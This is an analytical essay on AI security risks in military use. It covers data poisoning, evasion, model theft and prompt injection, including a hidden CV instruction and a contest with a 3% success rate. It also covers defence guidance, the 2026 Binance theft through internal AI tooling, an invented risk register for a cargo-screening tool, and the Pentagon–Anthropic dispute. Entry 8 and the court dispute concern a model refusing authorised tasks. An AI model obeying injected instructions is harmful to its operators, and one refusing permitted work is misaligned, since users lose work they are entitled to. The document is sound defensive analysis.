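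One side points out that an AI system is software running on servers, which attackers mostly reach through stolen passwords and unpatched programs. Kunertova takes roughly this view of military AI, and the NCSC's record of the past year's attacks in Britain supports it. In *SAFE-AI*, a framework from the US research organisation MITRE, Kressel, Perrella and colleagues (2025) argue instead that existing frameworks do not fully cover the risks of AI, and that assessors used to ordinary systems may overlook some of them.

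Much of the disagreement is about whether the weaknesses can be patched. A patch for ordinary software stops an attack on every computer that installs it. Some attacks on AI don't depend on a faulty line of code, so there is nothing for a patch to correct.

### Poisoned training data

An attacker who can alter the data a model learns from can make it learn something false. A US Department of Defense guide to AI cybersecurity (DoD, 2025) describes three methods: adding false examples, changing existing examples or their labels, and tampering with the learning process itself. The damage can stay hidden until the attacker chooses to exploit it. For example, if an image-recognition model is trained on pictures of tanks with a particular painted mark that are labelled as lorries, it may still recognise ordinary tanks and miss only those with the mark.

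Much of the defence is ordinary security. Access controls keep unauthorised people away from the training data, and a checksum (a short code computed from a file) shows whether anyone has changed a file since it arrived. Neither helps if the pictures were already false when the army bought them. Suppose 400 of 800,000 pictures are poisoned. A reviewer who examines 1,000 at random has about a 39% chance of seeing at least one, and would then have to recognise it as false. The acceptance test will not reveal the problem either, unless the test pictures include the mark.

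Once the army discovers the poisoning, its developers have to find the false pictures and retrain the model, or start again with data they trust. Kressel and colleagues warn that even vigilant monitoring may miss poisoning. The supposedly clean data that testers use for comparison may also be incomplete. The weakness is specific to AI even if the attacker reached the data with a stolen password.

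### Misleading inputs

The European Defence Agency's risk guidelines, *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence (TAID)* (2025), describe "evasion" attacks, in which an attacker changes an input slightly so that it still looks normal to a person but the model misclassifies it. The attacker does not have to enter the army's network, because an enemy can alter its own tank before the army's camera photographs it. Passwords and firewalls do not prevent this, and a program that checks incoming files would accept the photo because it is a valid image of the right size.

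Armies have long painted vehicles to deceive observers. Camouflage is an AI-specific problem only when it fools image-recognition software but not human analysts, so a net that hides a tank from both is ordinary camouflage. A ministry can tell the difference by showing the same pictures to the analysts and the software.

Developers can defend a model by training it on manipulated pictures with the correct labels, adding random noise to each picture before the model processes it, or watching for unusual activity inside the model. According to the European Defence Agency, each defence works against only some kinds of attack. Defences can also make the model worse at its normal job. Suppose a model finds 95% of ordinary tanks and 40% of tanks with a deceptive pattern, and retraining changes this to 91% and 75%. The retrained model finds more tanks overall only if more than about 10% of them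 carry the pattern. The enemy decides how many tanks carry the pattern, and can change the pattern once it stops working.

### Theft of a model

Stealing a model can be ordinary theft. The model is a file, and a spy can copy it from a server or recover it from a drone that crashed behind enemy lines. Encryption protects it as it protects missile plans, and armies have long designed equipment to resist inspection after capture.

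An attacker can also copy a model without touching the file, by sending it many inputs, recording the answers and training a substitute on the pairs. Each query may come from an account with permission to use the model, so access controls won't stop it. Security staff can limit the number of queries and look for unusual use. An account that normally submits 200 pictures a day would stand out if it submitted 50,000, but 250 accounts submitting 200 each might not.

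The enemy can then test deceptive patterns on its copy in private until one works. The European Defence Agency warns that such an attack may let an enemy choose when to degrade the system's performance. In a war, this could matter more than the loss of the design.

Other queries can reveal what the model learned from, such as whether photographs of a particular base were in the training data. Kressel and colleagues propose that if a model changes after exposure to sensitive information, staff must assume it now contains that information and protect it accordingly. A model that developers have adjusted using secret reports would therefore be secret too. Moving it to an unclassified network could leak the reports even if nobody moved the documents themselves.

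### Instructions hidden in text

A language model may follow instructions that it finds in the text it is processing. Prompt injection is an attack that exploits this. In December 2025, David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, compared prompt injection with SQL injection, a much older attack on databases, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*.

SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. In an SQL injection, an attacker types a command into a box meant for something else, such as a surname, and a badly built website passes it to the database, which runs it. Developers can prevent this by sending their own command separately from the typed text, so that the database never treats that text as a command. Such attacks peaked around 2010 and are now rare on websites.

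A language model has no equivalent separation. It receives the developer's instructions and the outside text as one sequence of tokens (words or parts of words), which it continues. Developers can label the outside text as data, or train the model to prioritise their own instructions. But the labels are also tokens, and unusual text may override the model's learned response to them. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve it. An army's tool for summarising intercepted messages is more exposed, because the enemy writes much of its input.

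In a 2025 contest described in Protos' *Scammers using AI tools to steal crypto via deepfakes and wallet drainers*, hackers competed for $170,000 by trying to make dozens of AI agents break their rules. More than 60,000 of their 1.8 million prompt injection attempts succeeded, or about 3%. Even the most resistant model failed in 1.5% of attempts. At that rate, an attacker with 100 independent tries has a 78% chance of at least one success. Newer models may do better, but an attacker would have the same chance against a model ten times as resistant after about 1,000 tries. In a database, separating commands from data stops the equivalent attack however many times the attacker tries.

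David C prefers to think of the model as a "confused deputy", an established term for a high-privilege program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. Developers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls a language model "inherently confusable", so an organisation using one has to reduce the likelihood and impact of an attack and accept the remaining risk. If it cannot accept that risk, it may have to do the job without a language model.

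Prompt injection is an AI-specific risk, although people also fall for forged orders and no patch can prevent that. An AI system summarising an enemy's letter may obey an order written in it, which a clerk would not do. An attacker may also be able to rehearse a deception a thousand times on an exact copy of the system, which is impossible with a clerk. Some of the remedies still resemble those for staff who make mistakes.

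The most useful remedy is to limit what the tool can do. David C recommends a rule from an online discussion between two programmers: when a model reads text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. Once an agent at a supply depot has read an email from a stranger, for example, it should not be able to order engines. If it must place orders, an ordinary program can check each order against a fixed list of suppliers and a spending limit. Filters that block suspicious phrases are much weaker, because an attacker can keep rewording the instruction. Logs also help, since attackers usually need several attempts, and the failed actions may reveal them before they succeed.

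If the rule were applied to intercepted messages, the summarising tool would have no privileges, since an army gives none to its enemy. The tool could not send files or change records, but a hidden instruction could still make it leave a planned attack out of its summary. Only a second reader or another source would be likely to reveal the omission.

### How official guidance treats these attacks

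Security staff work from catalogues of controls, which are safeguards such as locking an account after repeated wrong passwords. Official guidance on AI mostly reuses these catalogues. NIST's Cyber AI Profile, a preliminary draft from December 2025, likewise applies the institute's existing Cybersecurity Framework to securing AI systems, using AI for cyber defence, and resisting attacks that use AI. The first of these areas covers many AI-specific risks and the third covers mostly AI-amplified ones, so the draft's division is fairly close to the one used here.

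| Guidance | Keeps | Adapts | Adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoD, July 2025 | The department's risk process and its existing catalogue of controls | Authorisation: the servers and network need it, while the model needs only an assessment | Tables of threats to AI, but no new controls |
| Kressel and colleagues, April 2025 | Four of the seven steps in NIST's risk process | The other three steps, and 100 existing controls that AI may affect | Notes on each threat and the risk that remains, and interview questions for assessors |
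| NIST's draft profile, December 2025 | The framework's six functions, from governing risk to recovering from an attack | The priority of existing security goals | Advice on the three AI subjects |
| European Defence Agency, May 2025 | Data protection, spare hardware and quality checks | Testing, monitoring and retraining | Defences built into the model, within a list of 16 classes of remedy |

These choices do not show that existing cyber security is enough, because a guide can list a control that does not work against the threat. For example, DoD's guide for AI models in use includes "information input validation", an old control. It can reject a surname that contains a database command, but it cannot reliably recognise an instruction in ordinary English.

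The guide also makes it hard to check which controls are meant to stop which attacks. DoD lists 23 threats to AI systems in use, from evasion to theft, but gives only one general instruction to secure the system against all of them, followed by a table of about 120 controls and sub-controls. Kressel and colleagues match controls to individual threats, and list 15 against model theft but only six against poisoned data. The number of controls is a crude measure, but the difference is consistent with conventional security being better at protecting files than at judging whether their contents are true.

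Under DoD's rules, adding a model to an approved system does not usually require a new authorisation, though the responsible official can require one. This saves time, but a new model may respond differently to hidden instructions even if nothing else in the system has changed. If the department replaces models within 30 days of each release, as Hegseth ordered, officials will often have to decide whether to require a new authorisation.

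Misleading inputs could go untested because different offices check security and performance. The officials who authorise systems are not responsible for a model's performance, although DoD wants them to take it into account. Security assessors might therefore confirm that nobody has altered a target recogniser, and testers might confirm that it works on ordinary pictures, while neither tries pictures designed to fool it. The guide calls for tests in realistic conditions with an active opponent, which would cover such inputs if the opponent were allowed to change how targets look, for example by painting tanks.

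The European Defence Agency pays more attention to the model itself. Of its 16 classes of remedy, it recommends five against evasion, poisoning and theft, and it also recommends four of those five for accidental failures. Checking where training data came from, for example, can reveal both sabotage and carelessness. This overlap supports Khlaaf and West's case for assessing safety and security together. But the agency's work on attacks concentrates on image recognition and has no entry for prompt injection, so a ministry that buys language models will also need other guidance.

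### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026 thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blamed a North Korean state hacking unit, but North Korea denies responsibility. The case is useful here, although an exchange differs from a defence ministry, because Binance used AI tools internally and published a timeline of the attack.

The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026) reports that the attack began in June, when an engineer who wanted an AI coding tool downloaded a tampered installer. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the engineer's credentials, but the attackers had learned who else worked on its wallets, the systems that hold cryptocurrency. In September they posed as recruiters and persuaded another engineer to download a coding exercise that contained malware. ITPro's *Fake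 interviews, compromised laptops, and dodgy software packages* reports that Binance's protection software did not detect the malware.

On 20 October the attackers used this engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two other engineers' computers. One of these had permission to deploy containers, packaged programs that run on a company's servers. Nine days later the attackers used stolen credentials to deploy a container and ran a script that began the theft. They were still removing currency nearly four hours later, according to The Straits Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack* (2026).

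Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, argued in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the only new element of the hack was the victim's own AI. Segal said of the other steps, "None of it required a model". Cybore sells software that detects suspicious activity in video calls, so Segal has an interest in drawing attention to fake interviews, but the published timeline supports Segal's account of them.

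| Step | Old or new |
|---|---|
| Tampered installer | Old; the AI coding tool was only the bait |
| Fake interview and infected exercise | Old, and a well-known North Korean method |
| Use of the internal AI tool to reach two computers | Unclear |
| Permission to deploy containers | Old; one account could do too much |
| Stolen credentials and a malicious script | Old |

No public account explains how the attackers misused the AI tool. ITPro refers to a flaw in it, while The National's *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (2026) quotes Binance's vaguer phrase, "compromised internal AI tooling". If the tool could already run commands on engineers' computers, the attackers may have used it as an employee would. That would be an old method, similar to the one criminals used in 2021 to spread ransomware through Kaseya's remote management software without a language model.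 A bug in the code around the model would be equally familiar, and a patch could fix it.

The theft would include an AI-specific attack if the hackers hid instructions in something the tool read, or otherwise got the model to do what its designers had forbidden. Nothing published so far shows that they did. Segal is probably right that the victim's AI was the unusual part of the attack, but the way the hackers used it may still have been ordinary.

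Without the AI tool, the attackers would have needed another route to the two computers. They had been working on the attack for months and already controlled a computer inside the company, so they might well have found one. Tighter limits on who could deploy containers might have stopped them even with the tool in place. Giving each account only the access it needs is a long-established control that DoD lists for both servers and models.

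Binance's repairs were also mostly conventional. The National reports that Binance replaced the affected computers, cancelled credentials, and rebuilt its wallet system, internal AI tools and access controls. Segal advised running unfamiliar code only on a disposable virtual machine, a simulated computer that the user can delete afterwards. Employers should also promise not to punish anyone who reports an infection they picked up while looking for another job.

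In a defence ministry, ordinary security staff would be responsible for defending against nearly every step of an attack in which hackers use an AI tool. The ministry could tell from logs of what the hackers typed into the tool, and of what the tool read and did, whether AI testers should share that responsibility.

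## How to sort the risks when drafting a strategy

Strategy drafters have to assign responsibility before an attack, without the logs that help investigators assign it afterwards. They have only a list of things that might go wrong. The fullest public method for assigning responsibility at this stage is JSP 936, the directive on dependable AI that the UK Ministry of Defence issued in November 2024.

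### What the British directive requires

The directive adds to the ministry's existing safety and security rules. The hazard analysis it requires must cover security dangers as well as accidents and, if the system learns, should include faults in the data. The safety team for the whole system then turns any new hazards into requirements. For example, if testers find that the anti-drone classifier mistakes helicopters in dust for drones, that team might leave the classifier as it is and require the crew to radio the flight desk before firing in dust.

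The directive also warns that traditional ways of managing security risk may not be enough for AI. Projects must study ordinary security threats as well as attempts to mislead the model or poison its data. The findings go into the risk assessments for the wider system. This approach is close to the joint assessment Khlaaf and West want.

Each use of AI gets an overall risk rating, based on likelihood and impact, which determines who must approve it. Organisations within the ministry, such as the Army, can approve minor and moderate risks. Major risks go to a defence-wide committee, and severe or critical ones go to one of the ministry's most senior civil servants or, in exceptional cases, to ministers. The rating describes the risk that remains if the safeguards work as intended. A project that relies on a reviewer could therefore be rated moderate even if the reviewer turns out to have only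 four minutes for each report.

The directive gives no test for telling a hazard that AI introduced from one that was already there. The ministry's risk assessment toolkit seems to come closer. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), it covers how ethical considerations might increase or ease traditional risks, such as those to health and safety, and how they might introduce new ones. But the toolkit is not public, as noted in the *JSP 936* card of the AI Knowledge Tree, a set of online cards made with the ministry's research laboratory. Another card suggests questions for a project team, including how the system might fail, who would suffer, how someone might misuse it, and what would happen if nobody used it, which lets the team consider the harm from delay.

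### How far the ministry has got

*Laying the Groundwork* describes the ministry's work on responsible AI as at "a formative stage". Seventeen organisations, from the Royal Navy to the UK Hydrographic Office, have each nominated a senior officer to oversee it, and more than half have introduced guidance and training on AI ethics. In their statements, all the officers name a shortage of qualified people as the main difficulty. The ministry acknowledges that it is still turning its general policy into instructions for particular uses.

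The evidence comes from the organisations' own statements. The ministry praises their understanding of AI's risks but does not say how many projects have completed a hazard analysis or what those analyses found. Outsiders therefore know that the posts exist but cannot tell whether projects sort their risks correctly.

Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow examined the requirements of the JSP 936 directive in a June 2026 paper, *AI Assurance in UK Defence*. PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive* reports that they identified eight areas of difficulty, including whether evidence is adequate and how people and AI interact. They consider the directive a sound foundation that still needs better methods, guidance and organisational skills. Their study interprets the directive's text, so it is better evidence of what projects will find hard than of how often they fail.

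Some of the missing guidance has since appeared. Whittaker's *AI and Defence* describes a handbook that the Defence AI Centre published in 2026. The handbook has templates for a "model card", which records a model's purpose, performance and limits, and a "system card", which does the same for the system around it. Its section on law and ethics was unfinished when Whittaker wrote. Procurement is also a weak point, since CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026) argues that recent reforms have made British defence purchases faster without necessarily dealing with what is different about AI. It recommends redesigning the contracts.

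### British and NATO lists of AI risks

Other lists in national and allied documents group the risks differently. Britain's National Risk Register of 2023 listed AI as a chronic risk, meaning a long-running problem that gradually damages the economy or national security. It listed sudden events, such as cyber attacks on infrastructure, as acute risks. According to the government's assessment of generative AI to 2025, AI would mostly amplify existing dangers. Both documents are about threats to the country, so they help little with a faulty tool inside a headquarters. The UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* is more useful for that. It covers an AI system from choosing its use to retiring it, and starts from the principle that managing AI risk has much in common with good software development.

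NATO's AI strategy, which the allies adopted in 2021 and revised in 2024, is mainly about how they should use AI themselves. Its six principles are lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. It also warns that adversaries may interfere with allied AI. The British directive describes its principles as closely aligned with NATO's, though the wording differs. The Cove, an Australian Army website, compares NATO's "appropriate levels of judgment and care" with Britain's "meaningful human control".

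A drafter can turn a principle into risks by asking how a system might breach it. Reliability leads mostly to AI-specific risks, such as a recognition system that fails in the desert. Lawfulness and accountability lead mostly to older ones, because armies carried out unlawful strikes and officers avoided blame long before AI. A strategy that copied NATO's six headings would mix AI-specific and older risks under each heading, while one based on the British register would have a single "AI" entry that nobody could test.

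### A procedure for sorting

The eight steps below combine material from several sources, and nobody has tested them together. The first step comes from STPA, the next few from the marginal-risk procedure and the definitions of the three classes, and most of the rest from the British directive.

1. Name the loss to avoid, without mentioning a cause.
2. Describe how people do the task without AI, how often they fail, and what the force would lose by carrying on that way.
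3. Imagine removing the AI. If the danger would stay the same size, it is a non-AI risk.
4. If the danger would change, imagine ordinary software doing the task, and then a person in a hurry. Ask whether either would fail in the same way.
5. Class the danger as AI-amplified if either would, and as AI-specific if neither would.
6. Give the entry an owner, a test and a remedy.
7. Put the entries back together and look for ways in which they could combine.
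8. Repeat the procedure when the model, its data or its use changes.

The fourth step is the easiest to get wrong, because almost any failure resembles a human one if the drafter describes it vaguely enough, for example as "gives a wrong answer". For this step, two failures are alike if the same safeguard would catch both.

### An invented register

Suppose a naval intelligence cell buys a language-model tool to find ships carrying banned weapons parts. The tool reads cargo manifests, an ownership database and intercepted messages, then drafts a report on each ship. An analyst reviews the draft, and a commander may send a boarding party. The losses to avoid are forcibly boarding a harmless ship and letting a ship with weapons parts go. The cell examines 40 ships a month without the tool and 400 with it, so rejecting the tool would leave 360 ships a month unexamined.

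The ratings in the table assume that the remedies work, as the directive requires.

| Danger | Class | Rating | Owner | Test | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The draft names cargo that is in none of the sources | AI-specific | Moderate | AI testers | Trace every cargo claim in 300 drafts to its source | Make analysts open the source before approving a claim |
| 2. An instruction hidden in a shipping document changes the draft | AI-specific | Major | AI testers | Plant instructions in test documents | Stop the tool from sending reports; require a second source |
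| 3. The tool misreads forms from an unfamiliar port | AI-specific | Minor | AI testers | Score the tool on 100 forms from each new port | Give those forms to analysts until the score is good enough |
| 4. The database lists a ship's former owner | Non-AI | Moderate | Database manager | Compare 300 random entries with port records | Correct the entries and show the date of each |
| 5. A spy logs in with an analyst's password | Non-AI | Minor | Security staff | Have a test team attempt it | Require a second proof of identity |
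| 6. Reviewers receive more drafts than they can check | AI-amplified | Moderate | Head of the cell | Plant errors and count how many reviewers miss | Limit the number of drafts per reviewer |
| 7. The draft treats harmless goods as weapons parts | AI-amplified, for now | Major | Head of the cell | Give analysts and the tool the same manifests | Have a cargo specialist check each claim |
| 8. The tool stops answering questions about weapons | Part non-AI, part AI-specific | Moderate | Contracts office and AI testers | Ask a fixed set of questions after every update | Keep a second supplier and the old version |

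The directive calls for one overall rating for each use of AI. If the cell uses the highest rating in the table, the tool counts as a major risk and needs approval from the defence-wide committee.

The first danger is AI-specific because neither ordinary software nor a hurried analyst fails in the same way. Ordinary software returns a blank if the records list no cargo. An analyst might copy the wrong line of a manifest, but a reviewer could find that line. If a model makes up cargo, there is no source line for the reviewer to find.

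The fourth danger, an out-of-date database, existed before the tool arrived, but the tool looks up ten times as many ships, so stale records now reach ten times as many drafts. The register counts that increase under entry 6, which covers the volume of drafts, and leaves the database manager responsible for the records themselves. Otherwise two owners would pay to fix the same problem. The fifth danger stays non-AI only if an analyst's account opens the same files as before. If the tool has given every account access to all the intercepted messages, a stolen password is worth more to a spy, and the entry becomes AI-amplified.

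Entry 7 is hard to place because an analyst could make the same mistake, for instance with vacuum pumps. The cell can test this by giving its analysts and the tool the same 100 manifests of harmless goods that have possible weapons uses. Suppose the analysts wrongly flag 12 and the tool flags 15. If their errors were unrelated, they would have about two flagged manifests in common. If they share 11, the wording of those manifests is probably misleading, and a better glossary would help both. In that case, the danger is AI-amplified. If they share only two, the tool is going wrong where analysts don't, and AI testers should take over the entry.

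The directive lets a project argue that an AI system is no riskier than the people it replaces. The tool comes close to passing this test, with 15 errors to the analysts' 12. But as with the intelligence unit's reports, an error rate doesn't account for volume. If a quarter of all ships carry such goods, the analysts would raise about one false alarm a month from 40 ships, while the tool would raise 15 from 400.

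Entry 8 contains two risks. The first is that a supplier may forbid some uses in its contract, as makers of ordinary software can, and the contracts office can deal with that. The second is that a new version of the model may refuse questions that the old one answered, even though the contract has not changed. Ordinary software can also lose a function in an update, but a single test of that function will reveal the loss. A model may refuse one wording of a question and answer another, so the AI testers need to try many wordings of each question.

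Once the entries have owners, someone has to consider them together. Suppose a ship belonged to a sanctioned company until last year and the database still lists that company. The manifest mentions pumps. The tool combines the two details in a convincing draft, and a reviewer with 20 drafts to read that day approves it. Three entries contributed to the error, and none of their owners was looking for the combination. Checking the source, which is the remedy for the first entry, may even make matters worse, because the analyst finds an official record that supports the claim.

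This calls for a requirement on the whole system. For example, nobody may board a ship until an analyst who has not seen the draft has read the sources and reached the same conclusion. The commander of the boarding force could be responsible for enforcing it. Similarly, the UK Ministry of Defence recommends that an expert check AI output that supports risky decisions, and it requires a label on documents that AI helped to produce. Such a label on the 2026 report about the Chinese ship might have prompted officials to check it before aircraft took off.

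When the supplier releases a new model, the cell has to retest the first three entries, the seventh and the model's part of the eighth. It should also check whether reviewers still catch planted errors, because these may be harder to spot in more fluent text. A new model doesn't affect the age of the database or the strength of the passwords, so the owners of those risks can carry on as before. Sorting the risks saves repeated work, which would help a cell meet the American memorandum's target of fielding each new model within 30 days of its release. The cell still has to recheck the combinations every time, since the new model may rely more on the database than the old one did. AI Knowledge Tree's *How often are ethical risk assessments required?* also recommends regular reviews even when nothing obvious has changed.

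### What a wrong class costs

Suppose the cell raised 30 false alarms last year, 24 because of stale ownership entries and 6 because of the model. It can fund one of two projects. More AI testing would halve the model's errors and prevent 3 false alarms a year. Repairing the database would remove three-quarters of the stale entries and prevent 18. A planner who has filed all 30 under "AI errors" will probably choose the testing. The test results may look reassuring, because the model copies the stale entries accurately. The database that listed the school in Minab as a military site needed the same kind of repair.

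The opposite mistake is to patch software when the model is unfit for the task. Suppose the tool misreads forms from a port where clerks write cargo codes by hand. The cell reports a software fault, and programmers improve the part that opens the files. Their test passes because the files open, but the model still misreads the codes. Three such patches take 18 weeks, and at 20 ships a month, the tool processes forms for about 80 ships from that port in that time. AI testers could have checked the model's readings of 100 forms in the first week and told the cell to give the port's forms to its analysts.

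*Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) argues that buyers of AI have to consider changing conditions and keep monitoring the system, because a good score on a fixed test is not enough. Monitoring and repair will not always be enough either. The British directive accepts that the uncertainty will be too great in some applications, and forbids the use of AI in them.

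### When the category decides the legal power

The eighth entry resembles a real dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, in which the name given to the risk affected what the government could legally do. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

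On 27 February and 3 March 2026, President Trump and Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. They also ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products permanently and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). Croxton (2026) notes in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* that the label more often goes to companies suspected of ties to adversary governments.

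Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, points out that officials responded to the disagreement by using a rarely invoked supply-chain law. That law gave them power over contractors' work for the department as well as the department's own purchases. They could have treated the disagreement as an ordinary contract problem and wound down the relationship through normal purchasing channels.

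Anthropic (2026) explained in a court brief that the US government used two laws, each of which led to a separate designation. One is 10 U.S.C. § 3252, a defence procurement statute, and the other is 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. The courts reached opposite results on them.

In August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled against the designation made under the defence statute. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Lin called the designation "unlawful retaliation" and found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security. On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation. The majority did not disagree with Lin's conclusions, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic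 A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority held that the second law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* explains that, in the majority's reading, a supplier can be a risk under this law if it might deny or limit functions the government considers necessary, even without hostile intent. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

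The Pentagon's case combines an AI-specific risk with an older kind of risk. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, described the older one on television in November. According to Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he said the problem was "just" that Anthropic's terms of service forbid uses such as weapons development, which is the work the department's suppliers exist to do. A maker of radar parts could impose similar terms, so this is a non-AI risk.

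The new part of the risk concerns the model itself. The majority wrote that the department could reasonably fear Anthropic might alter Claude so that it refused authorised tasks. When the court heard the case in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. This opacity is the stronger argument for treating Anthropic differently from a maker of radar parts. The department could reduce the risk by testing each version on its authorised tasks before use, but testing cannot rule out a refusal that appears only in unusual situations. The same risk applies to any supplier's model, including one whose contract permits every lawful use.

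On 13 October, Anthropic petitioned the full court to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the Secretary of War "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, and that Hegseth skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that seventeen former national security officials support the petition. They say a proper finding requires identifying a specific threat, then assessing the consequences, considering alternatives and recording the reasons before anyone acts. Hegseth announced the result four days before he signed the formal determination. The officials also warn that AI companies will build fewer safeguards if a safeguard can get them blacklisted.

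*'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (Foretek, 2026) reports that a think tank aligned with Trump has cited Anthropic's own statements about the dangers of advanced AI in support of the Pentagon. On 18 November the administration urged the full court not to rehear the case, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the court would probably agree to rehear it, because the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Unless the court agrees to a rehearing, the second designation stands. The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work, but the ruling does not bar the rest of the federal government from using it.

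The drafters of the cargo tool's register should therefore avoid labelling the whole eighth entry "supply-chain risk". In American law that term can trigger powers that may be unnecessary for a disagreement over contract terms. The contracts office should record which uses the supplier forbids and whether another supplier allows them. The AI testers should record which authorised questions each version of the model refuses. If the ministry's lawyers later have to justify excluding the supplier, they will have dated records of the forbidden uses and the refusals.
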